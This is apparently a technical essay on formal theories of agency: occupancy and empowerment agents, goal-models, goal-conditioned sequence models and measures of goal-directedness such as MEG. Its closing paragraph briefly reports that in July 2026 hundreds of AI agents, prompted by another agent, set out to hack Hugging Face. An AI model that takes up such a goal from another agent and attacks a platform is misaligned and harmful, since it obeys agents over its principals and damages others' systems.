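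The agent avoids death only to the extent that staying alive lets it vary its actions. Suppose that at every step it has two safe actions and one fatal one, and that $\gamma=0.9$. Being alive is then worth 6.94 nats, and the agent takes the fatal action about once in 1,000 steps. With only one safe action, being alive is worth 1.80 nats and the agent takes the fatal action 16% of the time, so it survives for about six steps. Always choosing the safe action would produce no entropy, so it would be worth no more than being dead.

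### What the agents do in simulations

In the first simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent moves through four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. It has up to nine actions, loses a unit of energy at each step and dies when it has none left. They compare the occupancy agent with one that receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives, plus a tiny bonus for food, and acts at random often enough that the two have the same average lifetime. The occupancy agent explored all four rooms, while the reward agent spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which always moved at random, starved before it had seen much. When the occupancy agent's energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation.

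In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The occupancy agent lured the cat around an obstacle clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas up to 90% of the reward agent's circuits were clockwise. When balancing a pole on a cart, an occupancy agent kept swinging the pole within the permitted 36 degrees on either side, while the reward agent held it nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin with no reward for doing so.

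In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) extended the comparison to an agent that cannot see whether distant food is available. They placed two food sources in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid and adjusted the randomness of an active inference agent until it lived about as long as the occupancy agent.

| Measure | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
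|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

With much less randomness, the active inference agent lived far longer, averaging 4,883 steps, but spent 99.8% of its time at one food source. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but that comparison is less informative because the empowerment agent planned only five moves ahead and the sources are eight moves apart.

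Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also had to choose a penalty for death for the active inference agent. When they set it to zero, all but the least random agents scored near-starvation as better than being well fed. The agent's own target distribution implied a penalty of about 1,382, which made it cautious and kept it in a small area. They used 100 so that it would survive and explore. This choice probably made the agent roam more, so it doesn't explain the difference in the table, but it does show how much a terminal condition can change behaviour.

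### Where the apparent goals come from

For the occupancy agent, the terminal condition is the number of actions available after death. If $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is the number of actions in state $s$, then

$$H(A\mid s)=\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|-KL\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

With $\beta=0$, the occupancy agent therefore maximises an information-cost free energy in which the default is to choose evenly among actions and the utility of each state is the logarithm of the number of actions available there. This utility is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, in open space and 0 after death, compared with 1 and 0 for the reward agent. Both agents are rewarded for staying alive, and they differ mainly in that the occupancy agent also loses value when its actions become predictable.

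Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent with the divergence alone, which chose evenly among its actions in every state and soon died. They present this as a reason to use absolute entropy, but it also shows that the drive to survive comes entirely from the count of actions. Suppose a robot's designer lets its controller keep sending nine commands after the motors have failed. With $\gamma=0.99$, the broken state has a value of $\ln 9/0.01$, or about 220 nats, the maximum for any agent with nine actions. The occupancy agent would then have no reason to avoid breaking down. Empowerment handles this case better, because nine commands with the same result carry no information.

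The behaviour of these agents also depends on which variables are included in their state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that can open a fence confining a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta=0$ and nearly always with $\beta=1$, which they describe as a basic form of altruism. The agent frees the pet because the designer included the pet's position in the agent's state, so the pet's movements count as entropy. For the same reason, agents with a positive $\beta$ could be drawn to a room that moved them about at random, although far-sighted agents spent less time there because they needed reliable access to food.

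Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, compares the three frameworks as ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. Empowerment requires varied results to be controllable, and active inference requires them to fit the agent's model. Kiefer finds the constraint on maximum occupancy, which appears to have none, in how the designer divides the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states. A real body decays after death, which increases the entropy of the whole system, so an agent that maximised total entropy should favour death. This objection applies most directly when $\beta$ is positive. When $\beta=0$, decay adds no reward, but only because the designer has decided what counts as an action and what can still perform one.

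In the simulations, simple conditions produced elaborate behaviour that nobody had programmed, such as the mouse leading the cat around the obstacle. But the goal this behaviour serves, staying in states with many available actions, was built into the set-up. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that reducing the agent's energy capacity made it eat more often, much as reducing the weight on entropy did for an agent rewarded for eating. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour needs no reward function, but the designer still adjusts how often the agent eats by setting its energy capacity.

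### A reward for being unpredictable

The other part of the occupancy agent's objective does depart from expected utility. The agent's reward for taking action $a$ is $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, which depends on how likely it was to take that action. Suppose it chooses once between A and B, and neither affects what it can do later. Its reward for taking A is 0 if it always takes A, but 0.69 nats if it tossed a fair coin to decide. The action and its result are the same in both cases, so a utility function would have to give them the same value.

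The agent prefers the coin toss to both A for certain and B for certain. An agent with the entropy term in the divergence objective has the same preference, but no expected-utility maximiser can. A defender of expected utility could make the probability part of the outcome, so that "A, chosen with probability one half" has its own utility. But then no two lotteries would share an outcome, so a rule about mixing lotteries would no longer constrain anything.

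The term weighted by $\beta$ is easier to fit into expected utility. In a known environment, the entropy of the next state is a fixed number for each state and action, so a utility function over histories that include the agent's actions can reproduce the term. A utility function can represent a gambler's enjoyment of placing bets in the same way.

### Preferences that openness cannot express

Suppose two rooms have the same layout, food and exits, but one has pleasant music and the other a shrill alarm, and neither sound affects what the agent can do. The rooms have equal empowerment, and an occupancy agent values them equally and enters each half the time. In both theories, a state's score depends only on which transitions are possible and how probable they are. A designer could make the agent prefer the music by adding an action to that room, but this would be a way of stating a goal.

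Goals that close off options are even harder for these accounts to handle. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment agent won't seek a state that somebody else wants it to reach unless that state is highly empowered. A Pacific salmon that swims upstream to spawn and die is a problem for the bolder claim that animals pursue rewards only to keep occupying future paths. It isn't a counterexample to empowerment, which Salge and colleagues propose as an account of what organisms do when they have no specific goal.

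The owner of the corkscrew faces the same difficulty. It can open a sealed bottle or leave it sealed, but it cannot reseal an opened one. If nothing else differs, an empowerment agent leaves the bottle sealed, because opening it reduces its empowerment from 1 bit to 0. An occupancy agent with $\gamma=0.9$ opens it with a probability of 16% at each step, whether or not it likes wine. It took the fatal action with the same probability when it had only one safe alternative.

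## Goals as models of a wanted world rather than scores

An agent that only keeps its options open has no way to prefer music to an alarm. *On Goal-Models*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026), instead makes goals richer than a utility function. It proposes that a goal is a "goal-model", the same kind of thing as a world-model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea comes from predictive processing, the view of the mind behind active inference. Predictive processing treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions, with beliefs mainly predicting observations and goals mainly "predicting" actions. Ngo calls his proposal inchoate because he doesn't know what a world-model is.

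### Detail near the target

Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function has to assign a number to every possible world, so the usual examples rely on simple features, such as the goods a person consumes or the welfare of each individual. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral instead has an ideal in which all the parts fit together. The architect may be unable to score how far a given building falls short of that ideal, or to compare a 30% chance of one cathedral with a 50% chance of another. Ngo thinks it is a mistake to ask for such judgments, since great architects are great partly because they refuse to compromise. They keep moving in whichever direction seems to lead to the ideal.

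A utility function does not have to use simple features. It could give every complete plan of a cathedral its own number. Ngo's contrast is therefore about what a mind can store and use, and he is probably right about that.

He also claims that goal-models, unlike utility functions, make sense of the distance between a belief and a goal, and of moving towards a goal. This is too strong, because Wentworth's translation gives a utility function a target distribution, and the divergence of the agent's beliefs from that target is a kind of distance, although it depends on $\alpha$. A goal-model also doesn't automatically provide a useful distance. If the target gives probability only to finished cathedrals, the divergence from it is infinite both for an empty field and for a cathedral that lacks only its spire. To count the second site as closer, the architect needs a separate measure of how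 buildings differ. Resemblance to the finished cathedral would be a poor measure, because builders sometimes have to demolish a cracked wall before they can finish.

Builders can compare a detailed model of the finished building with the site and list the differences, such as the missing roof on the north tower. They can't work out what to do next from a score of 0.7.

### Steering and choosing

Ngo's other example is a rocket fixed on a target. It keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects any error, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. He takes the example from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process, such as a program that tries out successive settings for a neural network, can evaluate many options, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system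 of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every step matters, and full feedback arrives too late to use.

The distinction poses a problem for Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which requires counting the possible outcomes. A selection process has an explicit set of options to count, but for a guided missile, an observer has to decide which other paths were possible and what an unguided missile would have done.

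Many systems combine the two. A chess program has to play each game well from start to finish, so it is a controller, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves. Demski himself doubts that the line is sharp, and considers whether the distinction is more between two ways of analysing a system than between two types of system.

Ngo thinks steering suits agents that are close to their goals, like a chief executive who keeps a company growing steadily. A student who hopes to run a large company is too far away to steer, and must first choose the plan most likely to succeed. But choosing a plan this way is expected-utility maximisation, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

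The rocket depends on a similar choice. Suppose one setting of its guidance system hits the target 90% of the time and misses by 10 kilometres the rest of the time, while another always misses by 100 metres. The engineer who chooses the setting has to compare these lotteries, even though the rocket doesn't. That requires deciding how bad each miss would be.

Ngo suggests that even choices between plans may come from a deeper control process, in which people maintain identities such as "I'm a good person" and adopt goals that fit them. When a commenter asked what makes one identity preferable to another, a second participant answered that new identities fit older ones, which ultimately trace back to whatever the brain's chemistry once rewarded. Ngo adds that people protect their identities by avoiding contrary evidence. An agent can therefore meet a goal about its self-image by deceiving itself,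 but doing so would not in itself increase a utility defined over states of the world.

### Parts that disagree

Ngo values active inference because it expresses beliefs and goals in the same concepts. Expected utility theory takes beliefs and goals as separate inputs, but real agents revise their concepts as they learn, which affects both. Someone who learns what a company is can form beliefs about companies and also the ambition to run one. Ngo's proposal still keeps the world-model and the goal-model separate, so it avoids the problem of making one state serve as both belief and desire.

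Ngo is dissatisfied, however, with defining a world-model as a probability distribution over observations. He compares this to defining a parliament as a device that produces laws at random, which may be technically correct but omits the disagreement and bargaining that lead to each law. He suspects that a world-model consists of many partial models that sometimes conflict, and that the main question is how they agree on a prediction. One candidate for representing such a world-model is the probabilistic dependency graph, a network of probability statements that may contradict one another. To get a single distribution from it, one finds the distribution that minimises the total inconsistency.

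Suppose one part of an architect's goal-model gives a tall spire a probability of 0.9 and another part gives it 0.1. If inconsistency is the sum of the compromise's KL divergences from the two parts, the best compromise is 0.5, which leaves 1.47 bits of inconsistency. If both parts gave the spire 0.5, the compromise would be the same, but there would be no inconsistency. The compromise alone therefore doesn't distinguish an architect who is torn about the spire from one who doesn't care, although only the first has a conflict to resolve. Ngo would prefer parts to settle most conflicts locally, without a global measure of inconsistency, but he does not say how.

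In 2025 he had sketched a theory of agents as coalitions, whose parts have their own goals and may compete. He argued that expected utility theory gives such parts a poor way to combine. Suppose two people, each with a utility proportional to the cake they receive, want to merge into one expected-utility maximiser. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under assumptions that look reasonable, that the merged agent must maximise a weighted average of their utilities. One person then gets all the cake if the weights are unequal. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest incentive could decide how it is divided.

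This example depends on the proportional utilities. If each extra slice adds less utility than the last, equal weights lead to an even split. Ngo's worry about trust is harder to answer, because people can lie about their utilities and may not honour an agreement once they have power. He therefore favours procedures that each party does best by following, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. He imagines that the parts of a single agent would trade in a prediction market to settle beliefs, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values.

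In Ngo's proposed voting method, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, and the agent scores a plan by how far its outcomes diverge from those probabilities. If 60% of the votes are for a stone vault and 40% for a wooden roof, a plan that guarantees stone has a divergence of 0.74 bits, one that guarantees wood has 1.32 bits, and one that draws lots in those proportions has zero. This is the divergence objective, but here its preference for mixtures is meant to give each faction a fair share of control. Ngo accepts that this conflicts with expected utility, and recognises that whoever loses a draw has a reason to break the agreement.

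Whether a coalition counts as one agent is a separate question. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) counts a group as an agent to the extent that an observer can predict its joint actions by treating them as rational and goal-directed. The paper uses this criterion to compare voting mechanisms. The criterion concerns behaviour, so it does not settle whether the group contains anything like a goal-model.

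### Choosing between imperfect cathedrals

A model of a goal that specifies only which outcomes are closer to the ideal, and which changes would improve them, doesn't determine how to choose between risky options. Suppose an uncompromising architect must choose between two builders. One will certainly produce a cathedral at a distance of 5 from the ideal, while the other is equally likely to produce one at a distance of 1 or 8. The risky builder has the smaller average distance, 4.5 against 5, but the reliable builder has the smaller average squared distance, 25 against 32.5. The two measures favour different builders even though they agree on which of two finished cathedrals is closer to the ideal and on which changes would improve a cathedral.

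A goal-model that is a full probability distribution contains more information. If a cathedral's probability halves with each unit of distance, its code length grows in proportion to distance, and the cross-entropy objective favours the risky builder. If the distribution is a bell curve, code length grows with the square of distance, and the same objective favours the reliable builder. In both cases the architect maximises expected utility. The divergence objective would instead give the risky builder a bonus of one bit, which reverses the bell-curve decision when the standard deviation is above about 2.3. Ngo specifies neither the shape of the distribution nor the rule for using it, so his proposal does not determine whether to take a gamble.

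One commenter on *On Goal-Models* compared a goal-model to a program's source code, and a preference ordering to a table of its outputs. On this view, an agent can sometimes derive a utility function from its goal-model, but that function may be approximate or cover only some options. If the architect's ideal provides no way to compare two flawed cathedrals, a utility function that ranks them adds a preference the architect doesn't have.

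The commenter thought that a table would be least adequate when an agent discovers that something it cares about doesn't exist. For example, if a family wants to rid its house of ghosts and then learns that there are none, a table of utilities for different numbers of ghosts is useless. A goal-model that connects the ghosts with noises at night and frightened children still gives the family a reason to repair the pipes. A defender of expected utility can reply that the family's utility function should have been about sleep and fear. That is reasonable, but the family would need something like the goal-model to work out which utility function to write down.

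### Acting out a prediction of success

Another commenter's example of acting from a goal-model was the decision transformer, a neural network that learns to predict how sequences of states, actions and rewards continue. To turn it into an agent, an engineer conditions it on a high final reward and carries out the actions it predicts. It needs no explicit utility function and takes little compute to run. It is also a form of control as inference, and the commenter warned that it doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to achieve the goal.

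The action may accompany success without causing it. Suppose a network is trained on the records of 100 patients, half with a mild illness and half with a severe one, and the records don't include severity.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with rest | 90% | 10% |
| Recovery rate with a drug | 100% | 50% |
| What the doctors prescribed | Rest | Drug |

In the records, 45 patients recovered after resting and 25 after taking the drug. Conditioned on recovery, the network predicts rest with a probability of 45/70, or 64%. But rest doesn't make an illness mild, and prescribing it to everyone would cure only 50% of patients, compared with 75% for the drug. An agent that chooses each treatment with the probability the network predicts would cure 59%, fewer than the doctors' 70%. Malenica and Murphy (2023), in *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL*, found that methods of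 this kind can learn poor policies when the data have unmeasured causes, which they say are common in health care.

A utility function would not solve this problem. The recorded recovery rates are 90% after rest and 50% after the drug. An expected-utility maximiser that mistook these rates for the effects of treatment would always prescribe rest and cure only 50% of patients. Both agents need a world-model that represents the effects of their own actions.

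*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested a related error with a padlock of 15 switches. The network learned from experts who knew the code, part of which changed from game to game. It therefore learned to predict success after flipping the last switches, even when it had only guessed their positions. Training it further on records of its own attempts cut the paper's measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training could not supply the missing part of the code.

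Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argue in *You Can't Count on Luck* that luck causes a different failure. Suppose one option always pays \$1 and another either pays \$1 or loses \$9, with equal probability. If earlier players chose the two equally often, a third of those who won \$1 had taken the gamble. An agent that conditions on winning \$1 therefore gambles a third of the time and loses 67 cents on average, although the safe option would have paid it \$1 every time.

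The agent can also misjudge its own later choices, because it picks its first move as if it would play the rest at random. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond and half the time after starting with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. An agent conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though after starting with a diamond it would pick two more and win.

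*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) analyses the remedy of retraining the model on its own play and then conditioning it on success again. In the card game, each round of this doubles the odds of opening with a diamond.

| Times conditioned on winning | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
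| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on a policy with the highest possible chance of success if the original players sometimes tried every action in every state. They also trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and conditioned it on winning. When it moved first against a random opponent, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining, with a draw counted as half a win.

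Karwowski and Douglas show that when actions have predictable results, retraining produces the same policies as raising $\beta$ in the information-cost free energy. Retraining therefore makes the agent choose more like an expected-utility maximiser that values only success, although nobody has written down a utility function.

Some tasks need little retraining because the best action is the same whether the player will later play at random or play well. Earlier research had found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, tends to succeed on such tasks and fail on others. Across 140 small, randomly generated problems, Karwowski and Douglas found that the more often the best action differed between these two cases, the worse the conditioned agent tended to misjudge its own future play (a correlation of 0.40).

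## Measuring goal-directedness by how well a utility function predicts behaviour

An observer who knew nothing about the training of one of Karwowski and Douglas's retrained networks could still predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to act on them. Under the physical stance, the observer predicts the system from its construction and the laws of physics. In Dennett's view, an observer may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Better predictions allow the system's behaviour to be encoded more briefly, so an observer can use information theory to measure how much a utility function helps.

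### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, borrow three examples from Dennett to show when each stance works better. Newton's laws predict the parabola that a falling stone traces, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain that shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo suits the intentional stance, because a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words.

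Yudkowsky had proposed comparing the length of a message that first states a goal with one that describes events directly. Orseau and colleagues make a similar comparison with Bayes' rule. They define a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a utility function for which it usually takes the best action. The observer doesn't know which rule or which utility function applies, so each hypothesis averages over many of them. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that the device and agent hypotheses give to the observed behaviour. If both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, then

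$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

The behaviour has a code length of $-\ln M_d$ nats under the device hypothesis and $-\ln M_g$ nats under the agent hypothesis. Each nat by which the code is shorter under the agent hypothesis multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by about 2.7.

They tried this on a marker that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the mechanical model, the marker's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. The model has to learn the response to each. It gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 the first time a situation arises, and after $k$ identical responses in that situation it gives that response a probability of $(k+1)/(k+4)$. In the goal-based model, the marker's goal is one of the balloons, and it usually takes a shortest route there. The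 table gives the code lengths in nats.

| Behaviour | Mechanical description | Goal-based description |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then turning to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

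The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue one also favours an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach at all. The marker that changed direction counts as an agent only if the model allows for occasional changes of goal. If it doesn't, the goal-based description takes 92.1 nats.

For the random walk, the method gives a 92% probability that the marker is a device, but this only means that the description of it as a device predicts the moves slightly better than the other description does. Both do worse than assigning each of the 100 moves a probability of 1/4, which would take only 138.6 nats.

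The result also depends on the observer's prior probabilities. In the general version of the theory, a device has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Since such a program can consist of a general-purpose planner and a goal, a goal-based description can be shorter than the best mechanical one by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs for their running time as well. But if the goal-based model's planning time is not penalised, nearly everything may then look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. They accept that the answer is relative to the observer.

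### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a system a score for each goal instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse knows where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

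The calculation starts from a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. Here the position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. For every expected utility that the mouse could attain, MacDermott and colleagues then find the most random policy that attains it, so that the model assumes nothing about the mouse beyond a degree of success. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, these policies have the exponential form familiar from Ortega and Braun,

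$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}},$$

where $\beta$ can be any number, including a negative one. The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of the actual policy $\pi$ is the advantage of the best of these predictions over a uniform guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;E_\pi\!\left[\ln\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\ln\frac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of options. When there are several decisions, the advantages add up.

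The model policy moves towards the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when $\beta=\ln 2$. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference between the two, 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Expected utility | Best $\beta$ | MEG in nats |
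|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $\infty$ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | $-\infty$ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. Neither is likely to behave that way by accident, and an observer who knows the utility function can predict both perfectly by choosing the sign of $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than random choice, but they leave this out for simplicity. Without the sign, a high score shows that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour but not that the mouse wants it, even though $U$ and $-U$ are opposite goals in expected utility theory.

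Doubling the utility function halves the best-fitting $\beta$ and leaves the score unchanged. The observed behaviour determines $\beta$, so the score has a fixed scale, unlike the code lengths in Wentworth's construction.

At the best $\beta$, the model policy has the same expected utility as the actual one, so for a given utility function the score depends only on how well the system does. The score equals the amount of randomness a policy must give up to do that well. For a single decision, this is the KL divergence that Ortega and Braun penalise, provided the default policy is uniform. Because MEG uses performance as evidence of goal-directedness, an unskilled system scores low even if it tries hard.

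If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score across all utility functions of some chosen variables. If these variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. They also prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through some nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. An observer looking for goals about next week can therefore look for goals about tomorrow instead.

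The experiments use CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. An agent following the best policy had a goal-directedness score of 37.8 nats with respect to the actual reward. When it moved randomly 10% of the time, that score fell to 2.4, but its score with respect to the best utility function a neural network found was still 26.1. With more random moves, both scores fell towards zero.

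In a second test, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each size. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The best utility function the network found scored between 32 and 36 at every size. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did, even though its policy was optimal for the actual reward.

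### Every behaviour is rational for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems an observer can treat as rational if the observer may choose both the goal and the beliefs. They describe a system by how it would respond, perhaps at random, to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that takes the system's actions, returns observations and sometimes produces a success signal that the system cannot detect. This environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal, and it need not resemble the real one. The observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if no other behaviour would have a higher probability of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment.

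Every system has an interpretation of this kind, because the observer can, for example, imagine an environment where success is impossible and all behaviours are therefore equally good. A stricter standard requires the system's behaviour to be the only best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic systems, and only those, can meet it. Random behaviour cannot, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do equally well. For a deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible, so even a falling stone can be interpreted as pursuing a goal.

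A test of agency must therefore require more than optimal behaviour. Orseau and colleagues penalise goals with long descriptions, and a goal that lists every action takes about as long to describe as the mechanical rule it would replace. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's actions from the variables that define its goal. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another, although Dennett proposed that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than others.

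The framework also shows how hard it is to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. Suppose an agent needs only one success and has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step. If it succeeds, it enters a place where action A would bring a second success, and if it fails, it enters a place where only action B brings success. The two places look the same. Ordinary Bayesian updating makes the first place 90% probable, yet the best action is B, because A could only bring a second success, which the agent doesn't need. An observer would predict B either by assuming that the agent believes it has failed so far or by assuming that it updates its beliefs normally and wants only one success.

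Representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's start from a ranking of lotteries or other prospects, and the resulting utility function is unique apart from its scale and zero point. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, because inferring an agent's preferences from its choices requires knowing its beliefs, and vice versa. The drawback is that very different imagined environments can fit the same system.

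### The objection that goals are in the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are meant to show that MEG gives strange results. If the grid contains no cheese, moving at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so a mouse that moves at random seems to be pursuing cheese perfectly. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is also optimal for reaching the black hole.

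MEG handles both cases. When the mouse's moves cannot affect the utility, all policies have the same expected utility, the most random of them is the uniform policy, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that this may answer their objection, but add that the result depends on how the observer models the situation.

Their point about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now or to claim the food for later. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. With a second mouse, each animal's best move also depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

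Looking inside the system doesn't obviously help, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given their raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a system, because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

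The measurements depend on an observer's choices, but they aren't arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the variables and the utility functions to consider get the same score, and no choice of utility for cheese gives a positive score to a mouse that chooses its moves by tossing a coin. If two goals predict the same behaviour in one grid, the observers can distinguish them by changing the grid, for instance by offering the mouse a piece of yellow plastic. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept the measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions. They prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, but experimenters also have to decide what to record in a simulation.

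*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the perfect size for slowing the water in a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Levine applies a similar test to a thermostat by wiring it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it calls for more cooling as the room gets colder. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The observer therefore still has to decide what to include in the system.

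### What behaviour leaves open

Even if we know every choice an agent would make, we may not be able to separate its beliefs from its goals. Suppose a doctor must choose a drug for patients whose genes are unknown. Drug A works only on people with a certain gene, and drug B only on people without it. The doctor switches from B to A when the share of patients with the gene rises above 60%. If the doctor values all cures equally, we can infer that they believe A is two thirds as effective as B, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 × 1. But a doctor who thinks the drugs are equally effective, and values a cure by A only two thirds as much because of side effects, would switch at the same point.

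Levine describes a theorem that generalises this method. If an experimenter knows an agent's utility function and can observe its best responses to many changes in its environment, the experimenter can recover the agent's causal world-model. The theorem covers decisions that don't alter the environment. If the experimenter doesn't know the utility function and makes no other assumption, many pairings of a world-model and a goal are consistent with the same behaviour.

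Knowing an agent's goal may still not be enough to predict what it will do somewhere new. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments to maximise the chance of a good outcome. They assume it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on its present patients. The hospital plans to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world-models that agree about the present patients disagree about the new ones.

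| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, either world-model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first world-model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second world-model | 80% | 40% |

An observer cannot tell from the present patients which treatment the system will choose for the new ones. Only 40% of the present patients have the blood pressure that the drug produces, and the data don't show how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed theirs. The advantage that the system assigns to treatment 1 could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

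Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice after an intervention of this kind. Roughly, this is easier when the new condition was already common in the old setting, and observing the agent in several settings can narrow the possible choices further. But if the agent learns only that its environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour. A high MEG score has the same limitation. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the environment.

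### Evidence from language models

Levine considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, after another agent gave them that goal. Besides the agents' behaviour, the investigators could examine transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the attack.

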